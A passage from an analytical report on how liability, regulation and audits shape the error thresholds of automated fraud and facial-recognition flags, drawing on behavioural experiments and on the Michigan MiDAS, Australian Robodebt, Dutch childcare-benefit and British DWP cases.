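It also matters which budget pays. Schwartz examined 100 American jurisdictions and found that half of the police agencies contributed to the cost of suits against them, but that contributing didn't necessarily leave them worse off. Some agencies receive a sum for litigation that they can't spend on anything else, and the city covers any excess. If a police department gets $5 million for litigation and pays out $3 million, it can't use the other $2 million. If it owes $8 million, the city pays the remaining $3 million. One more wrongful arrest doesn't reduce what the department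 can spend on other things, so its own *s* is zero even though it pays the bills.

In a small town, by contrast, a police agency may pay nothing from its own budget and still have a strong reason to avoid mistakes. Many small towns rely on outside insurers, which may demand new policies or dismissals after a run of claims, and Schwartz found that some agencies closed after losing coverage. These consequences come all at once, so an agency may ignore the first few claims and then change a great deal when its insurer threatens to cancel its coverage.

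Schwartz found only sparse evidence on whether financial pressure improves police behaviour. A common obstacle to such improvement is that senior officials can't fully control what officers do on the street. But they can control a system's threshold, often by changing a single setting, so damages could plausibly affect thresholds more than they affect the use of force.

### When rules set in advance work better

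A government can also set rules for deployers before any harm occurs and send auditors to check compliance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether such rules work better than liability: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each approach costs to run.

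The low chance of a lawsuit is the strongest argument for advance rules on automated flags. In a 2005 survey, Shavell similarly notes that people exposed to an invisible, odourless carcinogen can't sue over a harm they don't know about. Someone stopped by police because of a false face match knows about the stop but may never learn of the match. An auditor doesn't need to wait for a complaint. If an auditor checked one flag in 50 at random and charged the deployer 50 times the harm for each wrong flag found, the average charge per wrong flag would equal the harm, even if nobody sued.

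A deployer usually understands its own cases better than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. This advantage is smaller when the deployer has never measured its errors. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators lack information and that injurers sometimes escape paying for harm. It finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better.

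Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most new rules written for particular technologies. Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather the detailed, changing information that good rules require, and that large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour, whereas courts can apply general laws to new cases as they arise. This is a good argument against fixing one threshold by statute for every police force or benefit agency, but a weaker one against requiring deployers to measure and publish error rates, since the regulator wouldn't need to know the best threshold. General law also can't do much about wrong flags if 95% of the people harmed never win a claim.

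### Audits that count one kind of error

An audit can make things worse if it measures only some of what is important. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with a weak reward or none.

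Suppose a benefit agency has ten investigators. Six recheck flags, each clearing 200 honest people a year, and four search for missed fraud, each finding 50 cases a year. Auditors then start to penalise missed fraud and ignore false accusations. If the agency moves three people from rechecking to searching, it finds 150 more frauds a year but leaves 600 more honest people accused. The auditors would record an improvement, although at the running example's values the agency's move gains 150,000 and loses 5.4 million.

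The agency could also just lower its threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 benefit claims, the lower threshold cut missed frauds from 400 to 100 and raised honest claims flagged from 4,900 to 14,700. An audit that counted only misses would show a 75% reduction in errors. An audit that counted only false accusations would encourage the agency to raise its threshold, and at the higher threshold missed frauds would rise to 1,000.

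When possible, the obvious solution is to count both errors. But nobody can easily count the families who never applied for a benefit because they feared an accusation. In such cases, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests penalizing the counted error less heavily.

### Predictions to test

- Among deployers with similar software and similar aims, those that pay more of the harm from false positives will set higher thresholds or check flags more thoroughly. The difference will be largest where the cost share starts near zero.
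- Making it easier to discover a wrong flag and claim for it will reduce false positives, even if awards stay the same size.
- Negligence rules will produce many recorded human reviews but few overturned flags. Well-enforced strict liability will also reduce the number of people scanned or scored.
- Damages paid from a central fund will change little unless publicity or an insurer adds pressure. If Levinson is right, publicity without damages will work about as well as both together.
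- Where blame falls on individual reviewers, organisations will respond with discipline and training and leave the threshold alone.
- Audits that penalise one kind of error will reduce it and increase the other.
- If ignorance is the main problem, deployers will change course once they learn their true error rates, even though they pay no more of the harm than before.

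## Experiments and surveys on errors that fall on others

A deployer may set a low threshold because it does not care about the people it wrongly flags or because it does not know how often its system is wrong. Experiments can separate these explanations better than agency records can, because the experimenter decides who loses money and tells all participants the odds of an error. However, most of the decision-makers in these experiments are students playing for a few euros.

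### Punishing on uncertain evidence

*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which students decided whether to punish a possible theft. It had 144 participants in Bonn and paired each "judge" with a potential thief, though the instructions used neutral labels. Each pair had 2,400 points, worth €4.80, set aside for a children's charity. The potential thief could take the money, but in some rounds it also had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident. The judge saw only that the money was gone, and chose whether to fine the other player. Judges earned the same whether they fined a guilty person, fined an innocent one, or fined no one.

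Half of the judges said what they would do for every possible number of thieves among the 12 potential thieves. With four thieves, missing money was equally likely to be the result of theft or accident, and 18 of 34 judges would impose a fine of 1,200 points, while 14 of 33 would impose one of 3,600. With three thieves, the accused had a 60% chance of being innocent, and about 40% of judges would still impose the lower fine. Feess and colleagues left out a few inconsistent answers.

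These judges gave some weight to the harm of fining innocent people. They fined more readily when theft was more likely, and they wanted significantly stronger evidence before imposing the higher fine. But they differed greatly in how much weight they gave to a mistake. In the model that Feess and colleagues use, a judge who imposes the higher fine at even odds treats a point wrongly taken from an innocent person as no worse than two-thirds of a point lost to theft, while one who refuses to impose even the lower fine at those odds treats it as worse than two points lost to theft. Over 40% of judges were in each of these groups, so with a cost share of zero, the threshold may depend a great deal on who sets it.

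The fines went to the charity, so a judge could have fined a probably innocent person to help children. Feess and colleagues doubt that many did, because participants gave an average of 8.2 out of 9 when asked how bad they feel if someone innocent is punished. Still, about half of the judges imposed a fine at even odds.

Baumann and Friehe used a similar game in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* and found that punishers responded to the quality of the evidence but not to the size of the sanction. If that is generally true, people leave *H*, the harm of a wrong flag, out of their decisions, and a threshold chosen when a flag led to a phone call might stay in place after flags start to stop payments. The two results may differ because each of Feess's judges made decisions under both fines and could compare them, while Baumann and Friehe gave different sanctions to separate groups. An official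 who handles the same penalty all year, like a participant in one of those groups, has no second penalty to compare it with.

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni's *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* studied people who, unlike the judges in these games, had suffered from the offence themselves. The experiment put 192 participants, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, members received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing raised the group's total but left the contributor worse off. In most groups, members could then spend one token to deduct three from another member. The experimenters varied the accuracy of what members learned about each other's contributions. The reported figure was always right, right 90% of the time, or right only half of the time and otherwise random, and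 members knew how accurate it was.

Grechenig and colleagues found more punishment when information was less accurate, although they had expected less. Group members punished on 12.8% of occasions with perfect information, 17.5% with 90% accuracy and 25.2% with 50% accuracy. Each punishment became somewhat milder, but total punishment still rose by almost two-thirds.

Some of this increase is probably mechanical. Random figures make many generous members look selfish, so someone whose standards had not changed would see more people to punish. Members punished a low figure less heavily when figures were unreliable, but they did not reduce the punishment enough. An agency could make the same mistake by moving its system to a less reliable data source without changing the cut-off.

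These errors reduced earnings, which averaged 36.7 tokens a round with accurate information and 31.2 with 50% accuracy. Groups with equally bad information but no power to punish earned about 35.3, judging by their contributions, so at that accuracy the power to punish left groups worse off. The result does not measure the effect of the cost share, because a punisher paid one token whether the target was guilty or innocent. That payment corresponds to staff time in the formula, not to a share of the harm.

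*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) studied people choosing between errors that they would suffer themselves. In Copenhagen, 390 first-year economics students played a game in which a computer fined anyone who kept money back. With a probability of 25% or 50%, the computer erred by either fining people regardless of what they had contributed or letting them off regardless. The students then bid to replace one kind of error with the other.

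Even a selfish player should pay to replace wrongful fines with wrongful escapes, because players lose money when they are wrongly fined and keep it when they wrongly escape a fine.

| Size of fine | Chance of error | Selfish player's bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 25% | 3 | 3.8 |
| Higher | 25% | 4 | 4.6 |
| Lower | 50% | 6 | 4.2 |
| Higher | 50% | 8 | 5.5 |

At a 25% chance of error, the bids were close to what self-interest predicts, and at 50% they were significantly lower. Markussen and colleagues found no sign that students disliked wrongful punishment beyond what it would cost them. This weakens the hope that conscience will restrain a deployer with a low cost share. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the bidders always had their own money at stake and the computer did the punishing, so none of them had to accuse anyone.

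Markussen and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber that comes closer to a deployer's choice. One participant, the monitor, punished the others based on imperfect reports. In one version, the monitor could use a free system that sometimes misreported cooperative players or pay for one without errors. Players contributed less when the monitor had chosen the faulty system than when the experimenters had imposed it. People apparently react to the choice to tolerate errors as well as to the errors themselves, which is one way that errors that fall on others can also harm the deployer.

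None of these experiments varies the punisher's share of the harm while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could test the effect of that share directly by paying Feess's judges for each correct fine and charging different groups of them 0%, 10% or 50% of each wrongful fine. If the formula is right, the largest change in behaviour should come between 0% and 10%.

Even that test would provide little evidence about how much error an agency will tolerate. The most an innocent player could lose in the Bonn experiment was €7.20, and people may well be more careful with someone's home or liberty. On the other hand, the students had no targets to meet, no manager to please and no press coverage to fear if they let a guilty person go. They also decided alone. In an agency, a vendor may suggest the threshold, a manager approve it and a caseworker sign the letter, so each can feel that someone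 else is responsible for the error. The experiments do establish that many people will knowingly punish someone who is as likely to be innocent as guilty when they lose nothing by being wrong.

### Trusting a faulty system

Staff can also pass on false positives because they fail to notice them. Markussen and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants gave verdicts in abstract criminal cases. The participants were often wrong and erred towards convicting the innocent, which the experimenters attributed to faulty reasoning about evidence rather than a preference for convicting. An agency staffed by such people would accuse too many innocent claimants even if it cared a great deal about them.

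Automated advice also introduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's cue instead of looking for other information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

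The students followed the aid against better evidence on their own screens even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overconfidence in the aid therefore does not explain their behavior. Publishing a system's error rate may do little to change how reviewers act, because a busy reviewer would still have to check the flags to find out which ones are wrong.

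The aid also led students to miss more of the events that it failed to announce. Of six such events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at total accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but could easily overlook the errors it caused.

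Holding students accountable for their decisions seems to reduce their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by relying too heavily on an automated aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters held them accountable.

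The evidence on professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in flight scenarios and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect, possibly because the experimenters' instructions added little to the accountability professional pilots already felt. Pilots who already felt accountable did make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers both students and pilots, links that feeling to more checking of the automation. But careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

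The null result for pilots is a reason to doubt that a new accountability rule would make caseworkers and police officers check flags more carefully, since they are professionals too. The experiments also rewarded correct answers, whereas supervisors may punish reviewers mainly for clearing guilty people.

### Choosing for someone else

People may be careless with others' losses, or they may become more cautious when someone else will live with the result. Many experiments have tested this by asking people to choose between a safe option and a risky one, either for themselves or for another person. On average, the choices hardly differ. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall effect. Polman and Wu, in *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020),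 found that people took slightly more risk for others, with an average difference of 0.10 standard deviations.

The averages may hide opposite effects in different settings. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) starts from the theory that people take more risks for others than for themselves where their culture admires risk-taking, and fewer where it admires caution, as with physical safety. Medical decisions fit the theory's prediction of caution, since people deciding for someone else are more likely to refuse a treatment that carries a risk of death.

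*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports experiments in which 1,337 Norwegian participants, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders, chose between safe and risky plans for pensions, layoffs or salary negotiations. They chose either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and Mayiwar found no consistent difference between the two. The experiments with the three professional groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 to 0.39 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a small effect. But some earlier studies of similar high-stakes scenarios had reported differences of 0.66 to 0.78 standard deviations, which these experiments should have detected.

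Even a strong tendency to protect others would not necessarily protect the people a system flags. The participants chose for a client, a friend or a colleague, and usually had nothing to gain from the choice. A fraud investigator probably thinks of the taxpayer as the client, and the cautious choice for the taxpayer is to investigate, even though leaving the payment alone would be safer for the claimant. Caution on behalf of others could therefore lower the threshold for investigating a claim as easily as raise it.

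In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans about driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% said it was more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars but, for themselves, preferred a car that protected its passengers. The purchases were hypothetical, but the pattern suggests that officials could sincerely endorse a strict standard for false positives in general and still resist it for their own agency.

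Delegation may weaken restraint further. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead gave a machine a general goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, fewer than a fifth chose full honesty. A vague goal let them profit from lies without asking for any particular lie. An agency head who tells a contractor to maximise recovered overpayments is in a similar position, although lies in the experiment took money from a research budget rather than from a poor claimant.

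### Where jurors put the blame

The share of costs a deployer bears depends partly on whom juries blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused accidental harm. The four scenarios involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data, and each participant judged two. They divided fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the person using it and the system itself.

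Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. An AI system can't pay damages, so the experimenters then explained that it was not a legal person and asked these participants to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. If the company were responsible for everything its system did, it would receive the system's entire share. In 71 of the 97 new divisions, participants moved some of that share to the victim or the user, and in 40 of those the victim's share rose.

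One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the explanation, the participant lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%, although the facts of the case had not changed.

The figure of 71 includes people who scaled up all the remaining shares so they again added to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only the answers that gave the victim or the user more than this scaling would, and found 26 of 95. This stricter count is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because scaling up is a natural way to fill a gap, and American courts often do this when one defendant can't pay.

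Under the most common American rules, a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault. If that fault rises from 10% to 25%, the payment on a 9,000 award would fall from 8,100 to 6,750. In the running example, if 5% of wronged people win damages and the deployer pays them all, its threshold would fall from 0.29 to 0.25. This effect is small compared with the effect of so few people claiming at all. But a few states still deny any compensation to victims who are even slightly at fault, and there the same shift could eliminate an award.

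The experimenters then told some participants about rules under which compensation jumps or vanishes at a certain share of fault, and showed them how each division of fault would change the payments. Participants rarely moved a share across that threshold, and the few who did gave reasons other than the payments. Jurors apparently won't reliably soften a harsh rule by adjusting their findings of fault.

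These results don't apply directly to automated flags. A police force that buys facial recognition resembles the user in these scenarios more than the company, so the force would bear a larger share of an error's consequences if blame moved from the system to the user. The victims in some scenarios had also contributed to their own losses, for example by failing to check whether a kidnapping call was genuine. A shopper who is flagged because their face resembles a thief's has not contributed to the error, though a benefits agency might argue that a claimant did by submitting an incomplete form.

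### Stated tolerance

Most Americans do not share the view, stated by the English jurist William Blackstone in the 1760s, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, Blackstone's ratio implies convicting only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.91. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) surveyed more than 12,000 people and found that a majority considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, which implies a threshold of 0.5. A sizeable minority considered wrongful acquittals worse. An elected official who tolerates many false positives may therefore be following public opinion, not just ignoring harm that falls on others.

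Markussen and colleagues asked 190 of the Copenhagen students how fair the average participant would consider a wrongful fine and a wrongful escape, and paid them for matching the most common answer. For a wrongful fine, 58% chose "unfair" or "very unfair", compared with 45% for a wrongful escape. This difference leans towards Blackstone's view but is far smaller than his ratio of ten to one, although a fine of 16 points is also much less serious than prison.

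In six experiments with 3,484 American adults, people were more willing to accept wrongful punishments in principle, before any had occurred, than in practice, after they had. Deployers choose thresholds before the errors occur, when they know the people who will suffer from them only as a percentage. This may help explain why a system that seemed acceptable when an agency bought it can seem scandalous once newspapers interview the people it accused.

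Surveys about algorithms suggest that ignorance accounts for some of the public's tolerance. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about systems that predict outcomes such as loan defaults and reoffending. Most respondents underestimated how many errors these systems make, and were willing to accept even fewer errors than they had estimated. If they meant it, many of them would turn against systems they now accept if they learned the true error rates. But people can demand near-perfection in a survey without having to pay for it or give up what the system provides.

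Governments more often ask whether people accept a technology at all. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), which sets out plans for a British law on the subject, drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. It covered their awareness of facial recognition, how acceptable they found its different uses, and their concerns. Acceptance is only a loose guide to how much error people will tolerate, because someone who approves of police scanning a crowd for a murder suspect may be assuming that the match is nearly always right.

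Survey respondents have accepted enormous harm to foreigners in war. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which a nuclear strike would kill two million Iranian civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike, which would kill 100 civilians for each soldier saved. The attackers would know that they were killing civilians, so these deaths would not be false positives. But the public's approval indicates how little weight an armed force might give to civilian deaths if it followed its own public's views.

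## The record of welfare fraud systems

Benefit agencies have made hundreds of thousands of decisions like those in the experiments. These decisions affected people's incomes, and the agencies often did not measure how many were wrong.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system's rules in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five claimants against two contractors. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the system recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice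 answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

Many people did not answer because they had stopped claiming and no longer looked at the agency's messages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it demanded $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. State law set the penalty at two to four times the overpayment, depending on the amount overpaid. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

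A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud and to offer fewer innocent explanations on the form. But CSG also recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions and that the form make clear that a reply was required. The agency left out the warning about replying and let the software issue many decisions on its own. Even the review CSG proposed favored the system, since an examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with it.

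The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the agency's first review of these cases. According to the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades (2017), the state reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The agency later reviewed every case that had not gone to appeal, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports lower figures.

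| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across the full review, the agency reversed about 70% of its findings. If the 40,195 computer decisions include the whole first batch, the reversal rate for the remaining computer decisions was about 74%, so the first batch, at 93%, was worse than average. These percentages are shares of accusations, so they imply a precision of about 15% for the computer's decisions but don't give a false positive rate.

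The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so MiDAS was better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. However, many of the overpayment findings were also poorly supported. In 72% of the reversals among cases that staff had handled, according to an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter to conclude that they worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of these people may really have been overpaid. The reversal rate therefore measures how often the agency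 could not support an accusation of fraud, and it is still damning because the accusation carried a fourfold penalty.

Cases decided by investigators were reversed about half as often as cases decided by the computer, but 44% of the investigators' findings were still unsupported. The investigators applied the same decision rules as the software, and part of the gap in reversal rates may come from differences between the cases.

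The agency could have learned of its errors much earlier from appeals. The state auditor found that judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so these defeats had little effect on the agency.

### Where Michigan's penalty money went

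Penalties went into a state account that also received interest and penalties from employers. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for the state legislature, shows the account's annual revenue rising from $16.7 million in the 2011 financial year to $61.0 million in 2016. Gilman reports a larger rise, from $3 million to $69 million a year, but $3.1 million was the account's balance in 2011, not its revenue. More than half of the increase in revenue came after MiDAS started, but nobody knows how much of it came from people the agency had wrongly accused.

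The law originally reserved this money for running the unemployment agency. Legislators widened its uses in 2015, and in the 2017 financial year they spent $25.9 million of it on job training and moved another $10 million into the state's general budget. The agency used only $1.2 million for administration that year. So the gain from false accusations, *G* in the earlier formula, went largely to programmes and budgets outside the agency. If money encouraged the accusations, it probably influenced legislators and the governor more than the officials who wrote the decision rules.

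By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Refunds covered only a minority of reversed cases, 13% in the interim count, because the agency had often collected nothing. They also did not compensate people for other harm. When Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in 2016, for example, the agency went to court to stop her from escaping the debt, and it did not withdraw the fraud finding until the next year.

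Damages took much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that in July 2022 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights if state law gave them no other remedy. The state agreed to pay $20 million three months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science policy programme, puts the number of people in the settlement at about 3,000, out of about 40,000 accused. The settlement therefore comes to about $6,700 per member before legal fees, or about $500 per person accused. A lawyer for the class told Bridge Michigan, in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*,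 that members would get back more than they had lost. The contractors settled with four claimants for $180,000 in total, as InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings more than a year after errors began to reach its administrative judges, but it kept collecting on earlier findings. It took tax refunds and wages from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. The state committed to suspending collection and reviewing the remaining cases only in a court settlement in early 2017.

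### Australia: averaging a year's pay

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, involved a similar mistake with averages on a much larger scale. The Department of Human Services had long compared tax records with benefit recipients' declared earnings. Staff used to review mismatches manually, checking about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly without staff. The findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length, describe how the scheme worked.

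Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If the recipient did not explain the mismatch, the system divided the total evenly across the year's fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, a total of A$26,000, then stop work and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$200.

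| In each fortnight on benefits | True figures | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the student seems to owe A$5,200, and a 10% penalty raises this to A$5,720, although every declaration was correct. Austaxpolicy describes a student who had this problem after working full-time for six months and then studying. Averaging would not have harmed someone on the same pay all year, but it was least accurate for the people it was most likely to be used on. Around 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods in 2014, and people who need benefits for only part of a year have usually just lost or left a job.

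Recipients had to prove the average wrong, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would judge most recipients on averages. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people processed online, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

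Nobody established how many of these debts were false. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. But it cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, including those of people who had been overpaid, so these totals measure how much money the government demanded without adequate proof and can't give a false positive rate. Staff could have made a rough estimate during the pilot with little effort, by obtaining payslips for a few hundred people and comparing them with the averages. The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the pilot.

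### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

By January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts. Ministers attacked the people who complained, and officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, about the earlier legal advice. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading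 the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people and did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

Tribunals also rejected averaging in individual cases. The department recalculated those debts and kept using averages for everyone else. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling, but the department didn't file one, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. In terms of the earlier model, giving in to the few people who fought kept down both the chance that others would claim and the deployer's cost share. When a claimant went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department tried to end the case by recalculating the debt to zero. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser said that these could not prove a debt. That was almost three years after the public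 outcry and five years after the first legal warning.

Officials knew about many of Robodebt's errors from January 2017 and kept the scheme running, so ignorance can't explain the whole delay in ending it. They may have continued because they bore little of the harm, but the budget might also explain the delay. The government had announced savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt, and ending the scheme meant giving up most of them. We can't tell from this case how officials would have acted if they had faced the same savings target but borne more of the harm.

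The government settled a class action in 2020 and paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered evidence new to the claimants' lawyers, who sought to reopen the case. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more without admitting liability. This included A$475 million in compensation, from which a company that had funded the lawsuit sought A$71.25 million. Under the proposal, most people who had repaid a false debt would receive a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750, while those who had suffered a personal injury could seek up to A$50,000. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the first payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones from mid-2028.

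The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, much of which the government had no right to collect. Compensation comes to A$587 million, or about A$1,500 for each of the 381,000 people who received refunds. That may well be less than the harm done to someone who spent months fighting a debt collector.

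### The Netherlands: an assumption of 80% guilt

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who could not document their costs. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid €200 of their own contribution could owe the full €10,000. This multiplied *H*, the harm from a wrong flag, without changing how often flags were wrong. The country's highest administrative court accepted the rule until October 2019.

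A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model used Dutch nationality as one indicator, so foreigners were more likely to be checked. Separately, investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped benefits for its customers as a group. They reportedly assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were guilty and 20% were innocent.

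Agencies rarely state the error they tolerate this explicitly. In a group of 300 families, officials who believed the assumption expected to cut off 60 innocent ones. By the earlier formula, acting on an 80% chance of guilt is consistent with treating a wrongful stop as up to four times as bad as a rightful stop is good. This threshold is stricter than the even odds implied by most answers in Garrett and Mitchell's survey. It would be defensible if a stop meant a short delay, but it is much harder to defend when a stop could be followed by a demand to repay years of benefits. The 80% was also an assumption about the group, and checking each family's file could have separated many of the innocent parents from the guilty ones.

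In December 2020, a few weeks before the affair brought down the government, the state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. That could exceed the money it had wrongly reclaimed, but some families had also lost homes or jobs. The officials who made the assumption had no reason to expect that the state would have to pay this compensation.

### Britain: reviews before and after payment stops

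The DWP, Britain's benefits ministry, has used a machine learning model since 2021 to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan that covers living costs until the first regular payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to an official, who approves or rejects them. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that officials rejected about 7,000 referred requests over three years, saving less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per rejection. If a needless check costs £22, as it seems to have done in the housing benefit system, a department that ignored the harm to applicants would break even on flags with only a 3% chance of being right.

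The 7,000 rejections are not enough to calculate the model's precision, which also depends on how many requests it referred. A DWP spokesperson called the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk". If that means three times better than picking requests at random, and 3% of requests are fraudulent, then 91% of referrals would still be of honest people, who would have to wait for a loan they may need for food or rent.

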